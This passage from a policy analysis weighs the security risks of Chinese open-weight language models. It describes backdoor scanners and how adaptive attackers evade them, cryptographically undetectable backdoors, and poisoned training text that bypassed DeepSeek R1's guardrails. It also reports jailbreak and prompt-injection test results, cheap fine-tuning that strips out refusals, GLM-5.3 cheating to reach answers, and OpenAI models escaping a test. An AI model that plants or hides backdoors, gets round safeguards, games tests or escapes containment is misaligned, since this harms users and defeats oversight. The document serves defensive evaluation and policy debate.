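General-purpose AI models can also do some of this work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inspected small language models and often identified the suspicious one, but usually could not explain what that model did. Another automated scanner, in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), found anomalies in clean models as well and labelled them "suspicious", so its warnings are of little use to a buyer.

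The next table sets each method's result under favourable conditions beside a harder test or an independent check.

| Method | Favourable test | Harder test or independent check |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | ROC-AUC of 0.98 in Shen and colleagues' own tests | Caught 43 to 92 percent in three model families that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested |
| Microsoft's scanner | Caught 36 of 41 models with fixed answers | For a topic-based trigger, 1 of 512 outputs gave a clue |
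| Bulut's reading of weights | Caught 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned models | Caught none of 48 backdoored adapters |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Found a trigger word in 14 of 14 backdoors | Found none in 16 tests against an attacker who adapted |
| GPT-6 Astra as inspector | Flagged a model poisoned during its original training in all 10 runs | Flagged a model poisoned in later fine-tuning in 7 |

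Buyers should pay most attention to attackers who adapt their backdoors to evade scanners. A state intelligence service would probably test a backdoor against every published scanner, while a criminal who uploads a crude one to Hugging Face may not bother.

### Watching the model while it runs

A model's internal activity can reveal a trigger as it arrives. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained probes on the sleeper-agent models. Probes are simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that the probes scored above 0.99 on the same ROC-AUC scale when separating triggered from normal behaviour. The probes didn't need examples of the particular trigger or the harmful act.

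*LLM Forensics* (2026) found similarly clear signals in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German. The internal features that detected the trigger did not always control what the model did next, so switching off the most obvious feature might leave the backdoor working.

Probes of this kind can react only when a trigger is present. That makes them more useful for monitoring a running system than for testing a model before purchase, when the buyer doesn't know which trigger to try.

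*SpecGuard* (2026) proposes another alarm, based on a common way of making models faster. A small "draft" model predicts the next few words, and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger makes the large model behave strangely, the large model suddenly rejects many more of these predictions. In the main experiments, at most 0.3 percent of triggered requests looked normal by this measure. Most false alarms came from requests with very short answers.

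The alarm can fail if the draft model has the same backdoor, because both models then produce the same harmful answer. A company using a small Qwen model to draft for a large one would have to consider whether both were trained on the same poisoned data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few insignificant digits in any application so that the classifier approves it.

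The first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoor activates only when an application has a valid signature hidden in its digits. The bank can test the classifier on as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find even one whose result the backdoor changes. This method works for any classifier, but the proof covers only testers who can see the classifier's answers and can't inspect its internals.

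A second method hides the tampering from someone who inspects the weights and even the training data. The dishonest firm follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used in it. The bank could tell the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one only by solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer.

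Large language models are far more complicated, and this second proof does not cover the way developers train them, so it does not show that Moonshot could hide a backdoor in Kimi K3 that no inspector could ever find. But if the assumptions hold, nobody can build an efficient test that works for every kind of model.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who only poison data can't get this kind of protection. If training on a set of labelled examples can teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender can run the same training on a similar set and learn to identify the triggers too. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory, as every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

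Kaneko's defender needs full access to the model and about as many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs as the attacker used. Someone deciding whether to install a model usually has no triggered examples. The result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. It therefore applies more to strangers who plant text on the web than to a dishonest developer, which controls every stage of training.

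### Protections that don't depend on finding the backdoor

Since tests can miss a backdoor, a company should also ask what harm the model's worst possible answer could do. Matsuoka argues that the most reliable controls sit outside the model, where its output can't change them. A firewall that blocks connections abroad works whatever the model writes, while an instruction not to send data abroad is weak protection because a backdoor can override it.

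For the insurers' claims tool and the engineers who maintain it, the main safeguards might look like this:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block outgoing network connections | The model or malware in its files sending data out | Wrong recommendations, or staff copying harmful output elsewhere |
| Give the tool access only to the claim it is reviewing | A backdoor reading or deleting other customers' records | Misuse of that one claim |
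| Have a person approve large payments and deletions | Immediate losses from a triggered answer | Staff approving too quickly |
| Review and scan generated code before running it | Many security flaws and hidden connections | Subtle flaws that reviewers miss |
| Load only files that can't contain programs | Most malware in model files | Harmful behaviour in the weights |
| Keep backups that the tool's account can't change | Permanent loss of data | Theft of data |

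These measures also protect against accidental mistakes and against attackers who trick a model with no hidden harmful behaviour, so they are worth having whichever model a company chooses. But an agent that can't reach the internet or change files is less useful. A company could give the model fewer permissions for sensitive work and more for tasks where a mistake is easy to reverse.

Network isolation gives little protection against a backdoor that works by giving wrong answers. The insurers would need to check a random sample of the small claims as well as all the large ones, because an attacker who knew the approval limit could stay just below it. Those checks could reveal that the tool was approving claims it should have refused, though they would not identify the trigger.

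Code review becomes harder as models write more of the code. A second model can help check the code, preferably one from a different family, since two derivatives of the same Qwen model might have inherited the same backdoor.

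## What tests of released Chinese models have found

No public source documents a backdoor that a major Chinese developer planted in an official release. Testers have found other faults, including political censorship and weak resistance to manipulation. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions certain political subjects. The strongest Chinese models are also good at breaking into computers.

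Politicians and journalists often call all of these "security risks", but they differ in what causes them and in whom they harm.

| Kind of finding | What testers look for | Who could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate backdoor | Harmful behaviour that someone planted and a trigger sets off | The model's users |
| Political censorship | Refusals and slanted answers on subjects sensitive in China | People who rely on the answers |
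| Insecure code | Security flaws in programs the model writes | Whoever runs the programs |
| Weak resistance to hijacking | Obedience to instructions hidden in emails or documents | The model's users |
| Weak resistance to misuse | Help with harmful requests | The public |
| Dangerous capability | Skill at hacking, or knowledge useful for weapons | The public |

### What CAISI tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the standards agency NIST, has published the most extensive series of government tests of Chinese models.

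| Model | Published | What CAISI ran | Main comparison models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Weights | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Ability, cost, hijacking, misuse, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not stated | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models, Qwen3-Next-80B | Ability, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Weights | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | Ability, cost |
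| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Weights | GPT-5.5, several Claude models, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | Ability, hijacking, misuse |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK's AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | Probably a hosted version | GLM-5.2 and leading US models | Hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Probably the weights | Other open-weight models | Hacking |

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* confirms that CAISI ran the 2025 DeepSeek models from their weights, so the faults it found remain when a company self-hosts those models. CAISI first published its K3 results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so its first tests must have used a version that someone else hosted or supplied.

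The largest gap in CAISI's testing is Alibaba's Qwen. It has more than 100,000 derivatives, and Airbnb uses it to answer customers, but CAISI seems to have used it only for comparison. NIST's list of CAISI news, as of early December 2026, includes no assessment of a Qwen model and nothing on DeepSeek after V4 Pro. The list may be incomplete, because it omits the test of Kimi K2 Thinking.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the Entity List, so it has some institutional reason to find fault with Chinese models. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later findings are more mixed, which makes them easier to trust. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and it rated GLM-5.2 well for resisting hijacking.

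### Agents that obey the wrong person

Suppose the insurers from the earlier example let their claims tool read and send email. A fraudster submits a claim containing an instruction to forward other customers' files. If the tool follows the instruction, the fraudster has hijacked it. This kind of attack, which CAISI also calls indirect prompt injection, needs no access to the model's training or weights, so it isn't a backdoor, but it may harm the customers just as much.

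In the 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords, all in a simulated environment.

That figure describes DeepSeek's models from 2025, and a newer Chinese model did far better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers placed attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. They first picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. They then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

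A company choosing an agent model in late 2026 should therefore look for results on the exact version it plans to use. The hijacking results for GLM-5.2 don't cover its derivatives either, because further training could weaken the model's resistance to hijacking.

### Harmful requests

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, for example by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US reference models.

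The US group in that comparison included one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but CAISI's summary gives only a combined figure. Tests by the network company Cisco allow a clearer comparison with Western open-weight models because they report results for each model. In January 2025 Cisco researchers tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. R1 let through all of them, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B 96 percent, OpenAI's closed GPT-4o 86 percent, and OpenAI's o1-preview 26 percent.

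Cisco repeated the exercise in November 2025 with eight open-weight models, this time spreading each attack over several messages. The success rate was highest against the French model Mistral Large 2, at 93 percent, and lowest against a small Google model, at 26 percent. The models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu fell in between. Weak safeguards were common among open-weight models in 2025, wherever the developer was based.

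CAISI's 2026 results for GLM-5.2 depended heavily on the kind of request. The model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the best of 30 public jailbreaks had little effect on that. The jailbroken answers often contained less useful detail than the ordinary ones. But the model refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software. The 30 requests each stated a malicious purpose, while the ten tasks looked like ordinary security work, so an attacker who leaves out the motive may not need a jailbreak.

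In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct.

CAISI tested the closed American models with all their public protections, including separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. It tested the Chinese models without extra screening, as a self-hoster would normally run them, though a self-hoster can add its own. The results fairly compare what each customer gets, but they are weaker evidence of how carefully each company trained the model itself.

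Screening does nothing against a self-hoster who wants the harmful answers, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away or edit them out. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the November 2026 House report, doing this to Zhipu's newest open-weight model cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Simon Lermen and colleagues did the same to American models in 2023. They spent less than $200 on retraining Meta's Llama 2 models, and the largest then refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests.

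### Hacking ability

GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when Zhipu released it in June 2026. CAISI rated it equal to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. UK AISI, a British institute, reached the same result on its own set of narrow hacking tasks. On one test, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

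That test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points at each stage, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 had moved ahead of GLM-5.2, scoring 32 percent to 24 percent in that round. K3 did not reach the last stage, which gives an attacker full control, on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest American models reached it on an average of 20.

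The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to between 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies with competent security staff should be harder to attack.

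K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers ran the leading US models without their outer layer of protection to measure what the models could do.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is stronger still. Zhipu warned about the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its September assessment, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

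Three other groups published tests within about a month:

- Anthropic's staff found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and the same techniques failed against protected Claude models (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).
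- Irregular, an AI security firm, ran 13 attack scenarios with several stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

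Anthropic competes with Zhipu and benefits if customers think Zhipu is careless, so its conclusion about safeguards deserves some caution. Its conclusion about ability is much better supported, since two government institutes and Irregular also found a large increase. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports the comparison with Mythos Preview, but that model dates from April and American companies have since released stronger ones.

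In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) describes the model as cheating to reach some right answers. This should worry a company that gives such a model access to its systems, but it isn't evidence of sabotage. It also isn't unique to Chinese models, since OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

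The same skills help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate that very break-in.

### Political censorship

DeepSeek's hosted service censors answers at two points. Training made the model evasive about some subjects, and a filter in the app can remove an answer after the model has written it. Self-hosting removes the filter but not the model's evasiveness.

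In January 2025, Zeyi Yang of Wired asked DeepSeek's R1 sensitive questions in the company's app, through the American host Together AI and on a local computer. The app began some answers and then erased them. The other two versions didn't erase anything, but they still avoided some subjects or repeated the Chinese government's position. The comparison shows that censorship occurs in both the app and the model, but Yang asked too few questions to measure how much each contributes.

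In *R1dacted* (2025), Ali Naseh and colleagues studied censorship in R1 itself, which remains when someone runs the weights on their own server. They assembled a large set of political prompts that R1 refuses and other models answer.

CAISI's 2025 tests found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. An April 2025 report by the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party described 85 percent of DeepSeek's answers on politically sensitive issues as censored or containing misinformation, according to Tech Policy Press. That figure applies to questions chosen for being sensitive, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter censorship.

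CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking the same political questions in four languages. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, about as many as DeepSeek's R1-0528. In English they agreed with 7 percent, and in Spanish and Arabic with even fewer. A company that tested the model only in English could miss most of the Party-aligned answers that its Chinese-speaking customers would get.

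Western models show a weaker form of the same pattern. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Multi-part case study on China's media*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus leaned further towards Beijing's position when researchers prompted them in Chinese instead of English. No Chinese regulator supervised either model's training. The most likely reason is that state media make up a large share of the Chinese text on the internet, and any model that learns from this text picks up some of its slant. Part of the bias in Qwen or Kimi may therefore also come from the training text, without being deliberately added.

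Further training can remove much of the censorship. To make R1 1776, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored subjects and retrained R1 on some 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity reported that the new model answered freely and reasoned as well as R1.

In an independent study, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager and colleagues wrote the start of a model's answer and let the model continue with a list of subjects it avoids. The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 passed this test at full precision, but a compressed copy again gave refusals in line with the Party's positions. The retraining had apparently hidden the old behaviour without erasing it, and the small errors introduced by compression were enough to bring some of it back. A developer's results may come from the uncompressed original, so buyers of a "decensored" model should test the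 compressed file they will run.

Retraining can also add political slant, so a derivative model's slant depends on the developers who adapted it as well as those who trained the original. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* cites cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local developers adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or to promote narrow definitions of rights.

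### Insecure code and political words

In the finding closest to a backdoor, the American cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike reported on 20 November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's full 671-billion-parameter R1 model from its weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the results. Its researchers gave the model ordinary programming tasks, then repeated them with an added detail about the customer, such as a location in Tibet, using 30,250 prompts in all. Without political details, 19 percent of R1's programs contained a vulnerability. When the prompt asked for code for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent, a relative increase of about 43 percent.

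In one case, the researchers asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community group. It built a working site with user accounts but often left out proper checks on who could log in and see the data. A similar site for a football fan club also had flaws, but less serious ones.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, about 45 percent of the time. It often planned the full program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. Western open-weight models given the same requests almost always complied. The Llama model into which DeepSeek had distilled R1's reasoning behaved much like R1. Meta had trained that model's original weights, but it acquired the behaviour from the examples R1 wrote.

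FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) suggests in its title that DeepSeek may have done this on purpose. CrowdStrike thought that unlikely. It proposed that when DeepSeek trained R1 to follow Party values, the model learned to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected its work on unrelated tasks. Other researchers had already found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became hostile in ordinary conversation, a side effect known as emergent misalignment.

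The size of the effect supports CrowdStrike's explanation. A saboteur would want a trigger that works nearly every time, as the planted triggers in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* did. But the word "Tibet" changed the outcome in only about one program in twelve. The flaws also varied between programs, so an attacker couldn't count on finding a particular one.

Earlier CrowdStrike results, which the Washington Post reported in September 2025, support the same conclusion. DeepSeek's code for industrial control systems had flaws 22.8 percent of the time. The rate rose to 42.1 percent when the prompt said that the Islamic State would run the system, and the increases for Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong were smaller. A general reluctance to help disfavoured customers would explain both the Islamic State result and the smaller increases. A plan to sabotage Beijing's opponents would not explain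 why the largest increase involved a terrorist group that Western developers also train their models to avoid helping.

The programs are no safer to run if their flaws were unintended. A Tibetan charity that used R1 to build its website would have received worse code either way. The practical defence in both cases is to scan and review the code before using it.

The closest thing to a replication is a 2026 test by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works largely for the US government. It found that four newer models, Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the prompt said the user worked for the US government (OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026)). If the result holds, the problem extends to models from four developers and to users whom someone in Beijing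 might well want to harm.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, objected that the prompts were unnatural. According to Fox News, he argued that telling a model its user works for the FBI may change its output for reasons unrelated to sabotage, and that a real agent would be unlikely to write such a prompt. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is standard in this kind of testing.

Unusual prompts are a reasonable way to look for hidden behaviour, since an attacker's trigger may also be unusual. But to show that the models treat American officials differently, the researchers would have to run the same tasks with control prompts naming the French police, the Chinese government and a large private bank, and repeat all the tests on American models. If the code got worse whenever a prompt named a police force, the likely cause would be the models' caution about sensitive work. If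 it got worse only when the prompt named American officials, and only in Chinese models, sabotage would become a much more serious possibility.

### The public record on backdoors

In August 2026 Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World reported that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). None of the later tests described here documented one either. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen found behaviour that depends on particular words, but neither showed that anyone had planted it.

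One known case fits part of the definition. The security researcher Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, DeepSeek later trained R1 on them, and the text let users bypass the model's guardrails. An official Chinese release therefore contained a hidden trigger, but an outsider had planted it, and DeepSeek was one of the victims. American developers also train on public code, so the same thing could happen to their models.

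Some officials claim more than the evidence shows. When the chairmen of the two House committees opened their investigation in April 2026, they said that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (House Select Committee on China, 2026). They had not yet received the documents they were requesting from the companies.

How reassuring the lack of a documented case is depends on how likely someone would have been to find a backdoor and publish the discovery. Suppose a buyer starts out thinking there is a probability p that a model contains one. Let d be the chance that researchers would by now have found and reported it. If nobody has reported one, the probability falls to:

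p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This example assumes a 10 percent starting probability that a model has a backdoor, a figure chosen only for illustration. For a crude backdoor that a common phrase sets off, d, the chance that testing would detect it, might be 80 percent, and a clean result would lower the probability to about 2 percent. For a backdoor with a secret trigger that an intelligence service has tested against public scanners, d might be only 10 percent, and a clean result would lower the probability only to about 9 percent.

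The clean record is good evidence against clumsy or frequent sabotage, because companies process trillions of tokens a week with these models and security firms would gain a great deal of publicity from finding a backdoor. It is little evidence against sabotage by a careful attacker, because ordinary tests will almost certainly miss a trigger that only the attacker knows. CAISI did not search for backdoors in its assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3. Microsoft's researchers tried their scanner only on models far smaller than K3.

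The same reasoning applies to American and European models. Nobody has publicly documented a developer's backdoor in Llama, gpt-oss or Mistral's models either, and outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models. A buyer who trusts an American model more on this point must be relying on the developer's motives and legal position, because the tests don't distinguish American models from Chinese ones.

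### What the House report claims

The November 2026 House report is more careful about hidden behaviour than the chairmen's earlier statement. The House Homeland Security Committee words the fifth finding as the models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Tests can indeed miss such differences, in models from any country. The finding is not a claim that anyone has found a backdoor.

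According to Bot Mutiny, the public evidence for the finding includes research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, assessments of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and the cheap removal of its safeguards. Only the research on code concerns a danger hidden from the user. The rest is about what criminals could do with a Chinese model, whether or not any American company had adopted one.

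The foreword also describes break-ins at several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October 2026. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. If so, the model followed its user's instructions, and the banks were harmed without having installed it.

The report's classified annex might describe a backdoor, or intelligence that a developer had agreed to plant one. It might just as easily contain only details about the developers' military ties, which one of the public annexes covers. Companies without access to the classified annex can't tell which, and have to decide from the public evidence.

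## Whether rules based on origin match the security risks

Origin-based rules, which restrict a model because of who developed it, fit some security risks far better than others. A developer's nationality is a good guide to where its hosted service sends data and how its models answer questions about Chinese politics. It also gives a buyer some reason to suspect hidden behaviour, although nobody has publicly shown that a major Chinese developer planted any. Nationality matters very little for malicious files or for crimes that other people commit with a model.

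### Six risks

In this table, "listing" means putting the developer on the Entity List, and "ban" means forbidding people to use its models.

| Risk | Does the developer's nationality predict it? | Does a listing or ban reach it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Yes for the developer's own service, no for self-hosting | A listing covers only controlled technical data; a ban on the service covers the rest | Self-hosting, or a host outside China |
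| Hidden behaviour | Partly, through motive and legal pressure | A listing doesn't; a ban does if the user recognises the model | Limits on what the model can do, and checks on its output |
| Malicious files | Hardly at all | No, because anyone can upload them | Scans, safe file formats and hash checks |
| Censorship | Yes | A listing doesn't; a ban does, but it also stops all non-political uses | Tests in the users' languages, retraining, or another model for political subjects |
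| Misuse by third parties | Only because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese | No, because attackers ignore both | Better defences, tests before release and chip controls |
| Dependence | It predicts which government could interrupt supply | A listing doesn't; a ban forces users to switch at once | Stored copies, a second model and competitive Western open-weight models |

The data risk depends more on the service than on the model. In 2025, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop. Self-hosted models don't use that channel, so extending a ban from the service to the weights would protect little additional data.

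Criminals who spread malicious files use whatever names will attract downloads. In April 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found six malicious uploads from one Hugging Face account, including a fake DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same campaign also imitated an OpenAI release. A company that refused all Chinese models would have avoided the fake DeepSeek model but might still have installed the fake OpenAI one.

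For users outside the United States, depending on American models also carries risks. Beijing's proposed export controls might delay foreign access to new Chinese models, but Washington has already cut off foreign users of American ones. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order of 12 June 2026 on Anthropic's models covered even foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 for everyone, and the model returned to the public on 1 July. Its sister model, Mythos 5, at first returned only for selected American organisations. A German firm that relied on Fable 5 lost it for more than two weeks, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

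The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) argues in a letter to the administration that this "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gives companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Some American politicians also want other countries to depend on American AI. In a July 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Office of Senator Cotton urges that foreign customers build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". Foreign buyers can reasonably worry about the American government as well as the Chinese one.

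### The case for origin rules

The most prominent advocates of origin rules are Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen behind the November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee. They argue that adopting a model exposes a company to the influence of the developers who trained it, and that "increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing". They also argue that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

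Together these points make a good argument. If no test can rule out a backdoor, a buyer has to trust the developer. Suppose an American model and a Chinese one pass the same tests. The Chinese state could order the Chinese developer to help it in secret, and has reasons to want access to American networks. A cautious American buyer would then choose the American model unless it was much worse or more expensive. Governments use similar reasoning for security clearances, where close ties to a foreign state can count against an applicant who has done nothing wrong.

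A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Let p_C be the probability that the Chinese model contains a backdoor that someone will use, and p_A the same probability for the alternative. H is the harm the backdoor would do, and C is the extra cost of the alternative. Avoiding the Chinese model is worthwhile if:

(p_C − p_A) × H > C

These figures are illustrative. An advertising firm might lose at most $100,000 from a backdoor and have to pay $50,000 more for an American model. Switching makes sense only if the Chinese model is at least 50 percentage points more likely to have a backdoor. A power company might lose $1 billion from a backdoor and have to pay $500,000 more for an American model, so switching makes sense even if the difference is only 0.05 percentage points.

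Nobody can measure the difference in probability, but even people who deeply distrust Chinese developers would be unlikely to put it at 50 percentage points, and people who trust them would find it hard to rule out 0.05 percentage points. The argument therefore supports keeping Chinese models out of the most sensitive systems much more than it supports banning them for everyone. Isolation also weakens the argument by reducing H, though isolation doesn't protect against wrong answers.

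The chairmen's second argument is that acting on Chinese AI is still easy now but will become harder once American users rely on it. They cite Huawei, whose removal from rural networks Congress had to subsidise, and the Chinese drone maker DJI. Federal agencies, police departments, farmers and power grid operators all bought DJI's cheap drones. The federal government did not restrict new foreign-made drone models until December 2025, when American users already relied on DJI's.

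Early action is cheap only if users have an alternative to switch to. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) itself found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that competes on price and performance. The committees also examined whether American policy forces companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Until a competitive American open-weight model exists, a broad ban would be costly even if Congress acted at once. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because a telecoms network relies on its manufacturer for maintenance and updates, while a downloaded model can run without its developer.

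Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says companies and utilities will ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). That is a good reason not to leave the choice to buyers when a failure would harm other people. If a backdoor helped to shut down a power station, the utility would pay for repairs, but households without electricity would bear much of the loss, so the utility has too little reason to pay for a safer model.

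The same reasoning is weaker for most consumer products. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (April 2026) claims that the two companies' choice of models threatens "critical infrastructure Americans use every day". Airbnb's assistant answers questions about holiday rentals and has no obvious connection to infrastructure such as a power grid. The claim is more plausible for Anysphere, since engineers at a utility might use its coding tool.

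The chairmen also see a deliberate Chinese strategy. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and they say that state funds and subsidised computing help the developers bear heavy losses. This is decent evidence that Beijing wants foreign users to become dependent, but it doesn't show that they will, because a customer can keep an old model and get the next one elsewhere.

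### The case against them

Writing for the Atlantic Council, the legal scholar JP Schnapper-Casteras makes the main case against a ban, arguing that governments should regulate "conduct, not code". He asks what a ban would mean for an American company that runs a Chinese model on local servers, for a model that an American start-up has improved, or for a derivative hosted in Europe. The defence ban on DeepSeek already raises this question about derivatives, and a general ban would raise it on a far larger scale. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* counts more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen alone.

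Rules based on origin block some low-risk uses and allow some risky ones. They forbid a hospital from using Qwen to summarise documents on a server with no internet connection, but allow it to install an American or French model that a stranger has poisoned. They would also miss ContractReader, the Ohio firm's version of Qwen, if the firm had left Qwen off the label.

A rule that misses some backdoors can still be useful if it stops others. The objection that a ban forbids many harmless uses is stronger, because the ban burdens every company that obeys it, whether or not that company's model was dangerous.

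"Conduct, not code" also works badly against backdoors. Prosecutors can pursue a developer for fraud or theft after the event, but a backdoor may do its damage before anyone knows it exists. Prosecutors would also be unable to reach a developer in Beijing. Schnapper-Casteras allows for this problem by accepting that the government may decline to buy particular models without barring private companies from using them.

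A Just Security article proposes testing all highly capable models, wherever they come from, and allowing them on the American market only if they pass. It says that treating Chinese open-weight models as too risky and American ones as safe is a "smokescreen for protectionism". This is a good criticism when the danger is a model's skill at hacking, which tests can measure. But the proposed tests, which cover hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control, don't include a search for backdoors, and the available scanners could miss one anyway. Testing therefore doesn't answer the chairmen's argument about trust.

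### The July letters

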